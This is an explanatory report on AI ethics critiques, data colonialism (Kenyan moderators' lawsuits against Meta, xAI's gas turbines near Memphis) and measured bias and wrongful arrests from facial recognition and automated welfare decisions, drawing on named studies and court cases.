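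Only 52% of the papers were concrete in this sense. Forty per cent mentioned no effect of algorithms on people or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal harm only in passing. Most of the latter (62%) named no group. Of the papers whose main subject was unequal harm, 89% named a group, most often by race or gender.

However, the share of papers that engaged substantially with unequal harm rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021, while the share that ignored it fell from 61% to 29%.

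Birhane and colleagues also looked at how researchers used ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the program that scores defendants. Many used the data to design fairer predictions of reoffending without asking how the data came about, why police and courts treat some people as more likely offenders, or whether better prediction would help those people. The welfare office's engineer made the same mistake by correcting the error rates without addressing the suspended payments.

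The results depend heavily on the scoring scheme. Two annotators scored 91% of the papers and agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but not that it measures what matters. For example, a proof that two definitions of fairness conflict may help many defendants without naming any. The annotators also skipped the middle of each paper, so they could have missed groups named there.

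Birhane and colleagues added their harshest label, "inadequate", partway through. One paper that received it described a system built with the Los Angeles city attorney's office to predict who was likely to be arrested again, so that social services could help them. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge the good intention but say the designers hardly considered how the system would look to the person it scored. The criticism is fair, though a reader might still think that sending someone a social worker is better than doing nothing.

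*A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) cites a separate four-year analysis of FAccT, which similarly found that quantitative work on fairness was displacing discussion of policy and governance. Birhane and colleagues' sample is now old. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the two conferences had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, more than three times as many as the sample contained. The sample's figures can't describe the field in 2026, but they show that AI ethics researchers could leave out the people at risk even while writing about fairness.

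### "Against Relationality" and the replies

The Stanford journal GRACE devoted a roundtable to Birhane's 2021 paper. The sharpest criticism came from a student, Mimi St Johns, in *Against Relationality*. She accepts that Western rationality and colonialism have a long shared history, but notes that Western writers such as Hannah Arendt made that case themselves. She adds that "lived experience" is also a Western idea, which goes back to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey.

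This objection only somewhat weakens Birhane's argument, because she openly relies on European cognitive scientists and the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin. She also says that the line between rational and relational thought is fuzzy. But she invites the objection by writing of "Western thought" as if it were one thing and by calling for the "supremacy of relationality".

St Johns's second argument is better. She points out that lived experience can serve any politics. Ernst Jünger, a German writer who despised liberal democracy, drew on his service in the First World War for a book that treats battle as an inner experience. In the welfare office, a claimant who has always followed the rules might want harsher checks on her neighbours, and her experience is as real as that of the woman whose payments stopped. Birhane can reply that she gives priority to people whom the system harms. But then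 somebody has to establish who those people are, and testimony alone is not enough to do that.

St Johns also accuses Birhane of rejecting statistics, without which nobody could show, for example, that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications in the United States. This misreads Birhane, whose 2021 paper cites studies of error rates as evidence of harm, and *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* is itself a count of papers. But St Johns has found a weakness in the claim, which Birhane takes from Collins, that statistics do not take precedence over a person's experience. An honest lone parent knows that the office was wrong about her, but she cannot know from experience that it was wrong about lone parents twice as often as about others. So anyone who wants to start from the most harmed group will often need statistics to find it.

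The roundtable's editors, Bayrau and Chinganga, take a middle position. In *Introduction to GRACE's Discussion of Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Injustice"*, they say that her analysis largely persuaded them. But as African scientists they benefit from Bayesian methods in some settings and think of themselves as members of a community in others, and they struggle to separate relational ethics from the rationality Birhane criticises. They suggest reading her as calling for healthy scepticism towards Western philosophy, which is a milder claim than some of those she makes but easier to defend.

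### Conflicting relations and oppressive communities

Relational ethics is little help when two harmed groups want different things. When the engineer corrected the fraud model, 78 fewer honest lone parents lost their payments, but 78 more people in the other group lost theirs. If many of the additional 78 are disabled, the principle "start from those most harmed" is not enough to determine whether the change was right.

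Birhane admits that such questions are difficult and says that communities and data workers must keep negotiating them. But she doesn't provide the rules a negotiation needs about who takes part and what happens if they fail to agree. Engineers have a similar problem, because common fairness metrics can conflict and there is no formula for choosing between them, although engineers can at least use the metrics to measure the trade-off.

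In *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, Kwak and Stefflbauer defend Birhane but think analytic philosophy could help with definitions and enforcement. One theory they discuss is T. M. Scanlon's, on which an act is acceptable only if one could justify it to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. By this test, an honest claimant at the welfare office could reasonably reject a rule that stops her food money because of a score, if the office could check her file while still paying her. But Kwak and Stefflbauer worry that Scanlon assumes everyone has equal moral standing, when in practice institutions listen to some people far more than others.

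Some African ethicists use the idea of moral residue, an obligation that remains after a justified choice between conflicting values. It doesn't help people make the choice, only work out what they owe afterwards. *Beyond the Algorithm* applies it to African hospitals, where a recommendation can be technically sound and still ignore transport or a patient's duties to relatives. A welfare office that accepted this idea would owe an apology and back pay to the honest people it investigated, even if investigating them was reasonable.

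Close communities can also oppress their members. St Johns argues that African traditions such as ubuntu contain strong beliefs in patriarchy and natural hierarchy, which Birhane leaves out. Kwak and Stefflbauer report a similar criticism, that people have used ubuntu to justify patriarchal, heteronormative and nationalist practices. They link this to the end of white rule in southern Africa, when ubuntu became a way to recall life before colonialism and some precolonial customs came to be seen as ideals.

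For example, a welfare official who knows everyone in town will understand a claimant's troubles better than any model does, but he may also favour his cousin and punish an unmarried mother. She would be safer with an impersonal rule. Birhane's first demand does protect the mother, since it requires the office to start from the person it harms most. But that protection comes from the moral premise about the worst-off, which a philosophy of connectedness would not supply by itself.

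### The AI Accountability Lab

Birhane's work has become more practical since 2021. About halfway through her doctorate in cognitive science, she turned to auditing AI models and their training data because she wanted to study systems with "real consequences on actual people", as quoted in the MacArthur Foundation's *Assessing AI's Service to Humanity*. She has since audited large image datasets, written about what she calls the algorithmic colonization of Africa, and served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

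In November 2024 Birhane launched the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin with a grant of nearly €1.5 million from three philanthropic funders, according to Silicon Republic's *An expert group to keep AI accountable launched at Trinity* (2024). She is now an assistant professor there. The University Times' *Holding AI Accountable* (2026) reports that the lab won a further €199,978 in June 2025 to develop a "justice-oriented" method of auditing. The lab says in its *News & Events* that the method will combine computational tests, theories of justice and existing regulations. The method could partly answer the complaint that relational ethics lacks a procedure, if it specifies what auditors should do when affected groups disagree.

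AI Accountability Lab's *Our Work* lists the audit method among its current projects, alongside several studies from 2026. In one, researchers examined how companion chatbots attract and keep users, which may lead to emotional dependence. In another, they read the terms of generative AI services and found that consumers accept responsibilities they cannot meet without breaking those terms. The lab also scores the training data summaries that EU law requires AI companies to publish. Birhane would not give data scientists a checklist in 2021, but her lab's scores now give regulators something definite to act on.

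## What do critics mean by data colonialism?

Data colonialism is the thesis that taking data from people's lives continues the colonial taking of land, labour and resources in a new form. Its best-known defenders, the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, set it out in *Data colonialism* (2018). People often confuse it with the different claims made in two 2020 papers. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) objects to foreign companies that profit from Africans through systems designed elsewhere. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) ask how inequalities left over from empire affect who does the work behind AI and who bears its risks.

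| | Data colonialism | Algorithmic colonisation | Decolonial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Control of daily life, which companies turn into data | Data, loan repayments and the market for local software | Fair pay, legal protection and a say in the rules |
| Who loses it | Nearly everyone who uses digital systems | Africans, above all the poor | Formerly colonised peoples, and groups such as Māori and African Americans |
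| How | Devices and platforms that record what people do | Imported software, foreign ownership, lending apps | Outsourcing, testing where laws are weak, rule-making by rich countries |
| Who gains | Companies that collect or use the data, including Chinese ones | Western technology companies and their shareholders | Powerful states and technology companies |

### Human life as a resource

Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue in *Making data colonialism liveable* that data exists only once somebody has arranged people's lives so that machines can record them. They therefore reject the slogan that data is the new oil, since oil was in the ground before anyone drilled for it. A warehouse operator, for example, has no record of how many seconds a worker spends between shelves until it makes her carry a scanner. They call such arrangements "data relations" and expect them to become as ordinary as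 employment.

Couldry and Mejias insist that they use "colonialism" for its historical function, not as a metaphor. That function was to dispossess people of resources and make the dispossession seem normal, so that capitalism could grow. Colonisers justified taking land by claiming that Western reason was superior. Companies now treat data about people as ownerless and claim that Big Data gives them superior knowledge. On their account, colonial profits made industrial capitalism possible, and data may do the same for a later stage of capitalism, which they call "still undefined".

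Shoshana Zuboff's better-known theory of surveillance capitalism concentrates on companies that watch their users. Couldry and Mejias think the change goes much further, into logistics, workplaces and platforms such as Uber, so reforming a few rogue companies or deleting an app would not reverse it. They credit the European Union's 2018 data protection law with challenging the idea that processing personal data is simply what companies do. But the law relies on consent, and people can't meaningfully consent to whatever a company may infer by combining their data with other datasets. Couldry and Mejias discuss the legal scholar Julie Cohen's proposal to limit such combining, but doubt that it could easily become law, because companies collect data in order to combine it.

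The breadth of this thesis is also its main weakness. If a lawyer in Paris and a farmer in Ghana are both colonised because they own phones, the theory does little to explain why some groups fare much worse than others, which is the question critical race theorists wanted to answer.

### Imported systems and foreign owners

Birhane distinguishes between winners and losers. One of her main examples is phone lending in Kenya, where two of the most prominent apps, Branch and Tala, operate from California. Phone lenders judge borrowers by data from their phones, such as browsing history and location. Birhane argues that the industry promises to lift people out of poverty but profits by keeping them in debt.

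She also cites the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, which paid out its 2019 profit of $620 million in dividends. At the time, the British company Vodafone held 40% of Safaricom's shares, and other investors, mostly wealthy foreigners, held 25%. But the Kenyan government held the remaining 35%, so if dividends were proportional to shares, it received more than $200 million, which it could have spent on the people Birhane worries about.

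Her argument about imported systems doesn't depend on who owns them. She cites research finding that mammograms, though successful in rich countries, are not an effective way to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there tend to be younger, see a doctor later and have fewer treatments available, so physical examination serves them better. Although this finding is about medicine rather than AI, it suggests that a hospital could import software that reads mammograms almost perfectly and still save few lives.

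Birhane also claims that imports hold back local products, and quotes a figure that Nigeria imports 90% of its software. The figure, which comes from a web page about digital colonialism, doesn't show whether imports hold back local software or Nigeria imports so much because local companies build little.

Birhane says she rejects only a business model that imposes outside interests, not AI itself, or even AI from the West. She praises a model that the Kenyan researcher Wayua and her team built to detect early disease in cassava plants.

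### What outlasts colonial rule

Mohamed and Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind when they wrote *Decolonial AI* with Png, who was at Oxford. The paper's central term is coloniality, the patterns of power that survive after colonial rule has ended. Its argument therefore requires only that old inequalities still determine who can exploit whom, not that companies are founding new empires.

They sort the results into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Oppression covers biased decision systems, such as those police use. Exploitation covers badly paid data work and testing products on people with little legal protection. Mohamed and colleagues say the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 and Kenya's 2017 elections, partly because those countries had weaker data protection than Britain, and planned to use them later in the United States and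 Britain. Nigeria fits this account better, since Kenya's vote came after the 2016 US election. Dispossession includes exclusion from rule-making. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows because it did not reflect their interests.

Mohamed and colleagues propose three remedies. Engineers should question their own assumptions while they build, people in powerful institutions should learn from those outside them, and developers should support political communities such as the Deep Learning Indaba, an African AI organisation. These are habits more than procedures, so engineers could make their usual complaint that the critique gives them no specific steps to follow.

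In discussing the risks of their own theory, Mohamed and colleagues warn that dividing the world into centre and periphery can oversimplify people's lives, and that scholars may end up "speaking for the oppressed".

In *AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, Nemorin and Bonami (2026) argued that data colonialism is too narrow a concept because it leaves out physical damage, such as that caused by mining in conflict zones for the rare-earth minerals used in AI hardware. They prefer the concept of coloniality for that reason. However, they leave labour, critical infrastructure and political economy to other work, and those subjects matter most in Nairobi and Memphis.

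### Data workers in Nairobi

Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, has labelled AI training data for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and moderated its content, removing violent or illegal posts. Most of the court cases concern moderation, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling. But labellers and moderators share some complaints. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT were all demanding that the companies acknowledge the harm the work does to people. One man Hellerstein interviewed had taught science to university students before he joined Sama.

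Moderators from several African countries reviewed posts from across the continent. They described spending hours on end watching videos of children being molested and women being killed, without enough access to counsellors, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained practitioners on site. Both companies could be telling the truth about pay while the workers are right about counselling. Paying several times the minimum wage also doesn't show that the pay was fair for watching child abuse.

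Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, was the first to sue, in 2022, alleging that Sama paid him irregularly and fired him for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued in 2023, after Sama dismissed them. They allege that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, then refused to consider hiring them. Meta argued that it had no activities in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial in Kenya, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports. The court also refused to keep the moderators on their salaries until the case ends.

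In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, but it has not yet decided whether Meta or Sama did anything wrong. The order is a procedural win, though allAfrica's *Kenya* presents it as a ruling in the workers' favour. One petitioner said the moderators were receiving no mental health care and most were getting worse as the case dragged on. The court heard the matter again on 19 October. By then the allegations included human trafficking, modern slavery and union-busting, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). The group wants $1.6 billion in compensation. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

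*Decolonial AI* fits this case best of the three theories. The moderators complain mainly about what the work did to them and what they earned for it, and a theory about turning users' lives into data explains little about either. Mohamed and colleagues predict that companies will send such work to poorer, formerly colonised countries, and they acknowledge that it also brings income and flexibility. They also expect labour law in these countries to be weak, which fits less well because Kenyan judges have twice refused to let Meta avoid a trial.

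The workers' dependence on one distant customer is harder to dispute. Sama had already stopped doing content moderation when Meta ended another large contract at the Nairobi office in April 2026. Sama then announced that it would lay off 1,108 people.

### Gas turbines near Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, runs a data centre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough electricity, so the company installed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act. It says that xAI installed the turbines between August and December 2025 without permits, and that there were at least 27 of them by April, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts.

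The NAACP says in its lawsuit that the pollution affects mostly Black neighbourhoods that already have high rates of respiratory illness. 92Q's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued By NAACP Over Memphis Data Centers* describes one of them, Boxtown, where 90% of residents are Black and the median income is $36,000. The surrounding county already led Tennessee in hospital admissions for asthma. At a public hearing in 2025, Boxtown resident Alexis Humphreys held up her inhaler and said she couldn't breathe at home.

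The turbines' effect on the air is much less clear. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, estimates that they could release more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, according to IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*. These are potential emissions, and how much of them people in Boxtown breathe depends on how often the turbines run, the wind, and the distance from the plant. Humphreys's testimony doesn't settle this, because she may have been describing earlier turbines at xAI's Memphis site rather than those in the lawsuit. Readings taken upwind and downwind of the plant, before and after it opened, would be far better evidence.

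xAI denies wrongdoing. Its strongest point is that Mississippi's environmental regulator told it in July 2025 that it needed no permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than a year. xAI also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that a sudden shutdown would disrupt computing used by the US government and millions of other people.

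The Justice Department sided with xAI, citing national security, and asked the court to end the case. The court refused on 19 October. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government may end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI its view, but held that the view did not bind the court and that a power plant on trailers is not a "mobile source". She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties or install pollution controls. Neighbours of the Memphis site have brought a separate class action (Akers, *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving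 Memphis xAI data center*).

The colonial comparison adds little here, because the residents' complaint isn't about their data. Nemorin and Bonami would rightly count the turbines as part of AI's physical damage, but that doesn't make the damage colonial. Americans already use the term "environmental racism" for pollution that falls mostly on communities of colour, and that term fits the accusation.

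Memphis and Nairobi both fit Birhane's claim that the line between corporate and government power is fuzzy. The Justice Department has tried to stop the NAACP's lawsuit. In another Nairobi case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan organisation allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. In both countries the courts have so far been more willing than the government to let people challenge the companies.

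### Objections to the comparison

An economist would probably point out that a company can copy data without using it up, whereas a coloniser who takes a field deprives the farmer of it. In 2016 Facebook announced a population map of most of Africa, made partly from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company gave itself authority over knowledge about Africans. But no African knew less about the continent as a result, and an aid agency might have found the map useful.

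Couldry and Mejias can reply that people lose freedom rather than the data itself. A borrower still has her browsing history after a lender copies it, but the lender can use what it learns to refuse her a loan. That loss is real, but it doesn't settle whether "colonialism" is a better description than "loss of privacy" or "unequal bargaining power". The objection also doesn't apply to complaints about labour or pollution, because work that damages a moderator's health, or pollution that damages a child's lungs, does take something from that person.

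Other critics find the comparison offensive because colonial powers killed and enslaved people on a vast scale, and being tracked by an app is nothing like that. Birhane acknowledges that the new colonialism, unlike the old, does not use brute force. Couldry and Mejias say that the methods and intensity have changed but the function has not. Their answer is coherent, but it makes the definition very wide. It would also cover the English landlords who enclosed common land, since they dispossessed people and helped capitalism to grow, yet historians don't usually call that colonialism. Mohamed and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they can say that a history of colonial rule still affects wages in Nairobi without likening content moderators to slaves.

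Accounts of data colonialism can also overlook the choices Africans make. Kenya's government chose to court outsourcing companies and to plan a national biometric identity system, which Birhane fears will exclude minorities who lack the right papers. Zimbabwe's government turned to China for face recognition. African officials made these decisions, and blaming Silicon Valley for them understates the officials' responsibility. Birhane recognises this, and criticises enthusiasts "both within and outside the continent" who adopt AI without questioning it. A defender can add that people may choose freely and still have only bad options, as when a government with high unemployment and little money has limited power to bargain with Meta. Still, the moderators who sued and the judges who heard them had some power too, and the theory needs to account for it.

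I think the hardest objection is that poor countries may lose more from being left out than from being used. When Meta ended its contract, the immediate result was that 1,108 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. Birhane herself says that better data could improve health care and schooling, and that the lack of it hides inequality between men and women in Ethiopia. Critics reply that better terms are possible. The moderators asked for counselling, better pay and a union, and some critics want communities to own data about themselves. But a company can respond to higher costs by moving elsewhere. How much workers could gain before that happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether anyone with a laptop can do the job or it requires fluent Amharic.

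### Which parts can researchers check?

Couldry and Mejias's largest claim is that data extraction is preparing the way for a new stage of capitalism. The claim may be a useful way to organise history, but it cannot yet be tested because they do not define that stage.

The narrower claims are much easier to check. Company accounts can show where Safaricom's profits go. Researchers could test Birhane's claim about perpetual debt by comparing people who just qualified for a phone loan with people who just missed out. If she is right, the borrowers should generally be deeper in debt a year later. Meta has said its moderators work at more than 20 sites around the world, so anyone with access to the contracts could compare pay and counselling for the same task in different countries. In the United States, researchers could test whether companies put gas turbines near Black neighbourhoods more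 often than near white ones with similar land prices and power lines.

The claim about colonial legacies is harder to test, but not impossible. Mohamed and colleagues cite research by Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego that links economic inequality today to past colonial activity. To extend this to AI, researchers could test whether companies send more data work to former colonies than to other countries with similar wages. However, adjusting for language would remove part of the colonial effect. Many companies choose Kenya partly because its workers speak English, and Kenyans speak English because Britain ruled them.

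## How well documented is harm from facial recognition and automated decisions?

Researchers have measured the errors of face recognition software far better than the effects of those errors on people. The errors are easy to check because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Other automated decisions often can't be checked against a known correct answer, as with the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for medical need.

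### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, first examined two photo collections that researchers used to test face software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They therefore built their own, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. Then they ran the photographs through three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, and got these error rates:

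| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 35% is very poor, given that guessing by coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The pattern also held among the South African members alone, which suggests that it wasn't simply the result of European parliaments publishing better photographs.

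Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program got 31.37% of darker-skinned women wrong and Kairos's got 22.50%, compared with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%. This suggests that public criticism worked, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too.

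Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching faces. Police arrested Robert Williams after a program falsely matched his face, and evidence about that kind of error has to come from tests of matching.

### NIST's tests of face matching

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. NIST separated false positives, where software matches photographs of two different people, from false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

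NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, a much larger variation than for false negatives. False positives were generally most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on the training photographs. In searches that compare one face with many, African American women had the highest false positive rates.

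The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that, in the same tests, NIST could detect no difference in false positives for software from six suppliers. Both descriptions of the tests are accurate, so a buyer needs to know which algorithm is on offer.

NIST still tests new algorithms. *FRTE Demographics*, its table last updated in March 2025, tabulates how both kinds of error vary by age, sex and race. Patrick Grother, who runs these tests, has charted steady gains in one company's software from 2017 to 2026, and names the use of old algorithms as a risk. His chart shows how often the software rejects a true match when it allows one false match in a million, so it can't show whether the gap in false matches between groups has closed.

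### What the British police software got wrong

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5 of the algorithm when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec says its upgrades greatly reduced bias.

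Police choose a threshold, the lowest similarity score at which a face appears in the results. Suppose they search for a burglar who has no photograph on file, and the closest stranger scores 0.78. At a threshold of 0.8 the list is empty, but at 0.75 it contains an innocent person. Police might still want a lower threshold because it also helps them identify the right person from a bad photograph.

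The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, published in December 2025, reports a test that the government commissioned. Testers photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. In 3,914 of the searches the volunteer had no photograph on file, so any match was false. The first seven rows below give the share of those searches that produced a false match, and the last row gives the share of other searches that found the right person.

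| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| All volunteers | 0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Right person found | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

At 0.8, the combined rates were 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Among Black people, the rate differed hugely between women and men, which is the kind of pattern that intersectionality predicts. Journalists reported that Black women got almost 100 times as many false matches as white women. The exact multiple means little because it depends on very few errors for white women, but the gap is much too large to be chance.

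At a higher threshold of 0.9, nobody got a false match, but the software found only 86.9% of the Black volunteers who were on file, compared with 91.3% of white and 97.9% of Asian volunteers.

A false match puts at risk someone whose photograph police already hold, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person they are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated the ethnicity and sex of the people who would be falsely matched if police searches had the same demographic mix as arrests. At a match threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9% of the false top matches, but they were about 1% of the arrests counted. White men would be 29% of the false top matches and were 69% of the arrests.

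### Why police lowered the threshold again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs raised the threshold for a match, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Those figures don't show how many of the lost leads were useful. The test results don't show this either, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, whereas many police images come from CCTV.

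The government has refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, so police are probably using a setting where the racial gaps are large.

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigator look at every match and seek other evidence before acting. In December 2025 the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone, but that this was "more by luck than design".

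The next month, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in a town more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he spent ten hours in a cell before detectives showed him a picture of the suspect, and that officers laughed at how little the two men looked alike. Thames Valley Police later wrote that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves, but that would mean the human check failed as well.

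Inspectors have since found that such checks are unreliable. HMICFRS, the policing inspectorate for England and Wales, reports in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. A match does not legally count as identification evidence, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

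The government has bought a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software found every volunteer who was on file and made no false matches, across a range of thresholds. This is strong evidence that large racial gaps are avoidable, at least with good photographs. But Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says the inspectors found police still using the old algorithm.

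Live cameras, which scan passers-by for wanted people, use different software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no statistically significant differences between groups at the two higher of the three thresholds it considered. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police nevertheless paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

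### From a search to six months in jail

Angela Lipps's lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, describes each step from a false facial recognition match to its consequences. In the spring of 2025, a woman with fake identity cards stole money from banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo. Police ran the photograph from one card through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, which matched it to Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee.

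Police in West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Fox News. The lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective presented the match as a positive identification and obtained a warrant. It also alleges that he never checked the travel and financial records that would have placed Lipps in Tennessee, and ignored a tattoo on her neck that the thief did not have.

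US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail or an interview. Officers then took her about 1,200 miles to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Prosecutors dropped them all on 24 December. By then she had lost her home and car, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. In March 2026, the city admitted investigative errors.

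If the lawsuit is accurate, the same software gave two police forces the same wrong result, and only one force acted on it.

### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

The best current count for the United States is at least 16 cases, which Clare Garvie, a lawyer at the research group Policing Project, gave in September 2026. Counts vary with the cases people include. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number at nine or more in March, and the ACLU counted 14 in April. Most of the people in the known cases are Black.

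The true number is almost certainly higher. An ACLU lawyer says police sometimes avoid recording that they used the software, and people who never learn of the search can't complain about it. ID Tech reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio got the charges against him in Kentucky dropped by showing that he was not at the bank. An innocent person without an alibi might have pleaded guilty.

A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, alleges that police made thousands of unlawful arrests after face matches. One officer arrested Jason Killinger because a casino's system matched him to a man the casino had banned, although Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later admitted he had needed corroboration and had none. The alleged arrests may not all involve mistaken identity,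 because an arrest can be unlawful for lack of evidence even when police have the right person.

Even with a complete count of errors, the error rate would depend on whether it was calculated per face scanned or per alert. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a live trial and got eight incorrect alerts, which they reported as 0.0009% of faces. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* puts the total number of alerts at 209, so about one in 26 of the alerts was wrong.

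Face recognition can also harm people who are never arrested. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. They noted that false matches were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

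### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no explanation of why a file had scored as high risk.

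Officials, not the model, decided what happened after a check. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. They thought the law gave them no choice, and the country's highest administrative court supported that reading until October 2019. They also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred those parents from an ordinary repayment plan. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, officials and judges, and the government resigned a month later.

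Some of the worst-treated families came to officials' attention because they used a childminding agency that investigators suspected, not through the model. In 2014 the investigators stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the agency, which was in Eindhoven. Many of these families had a second nationality.

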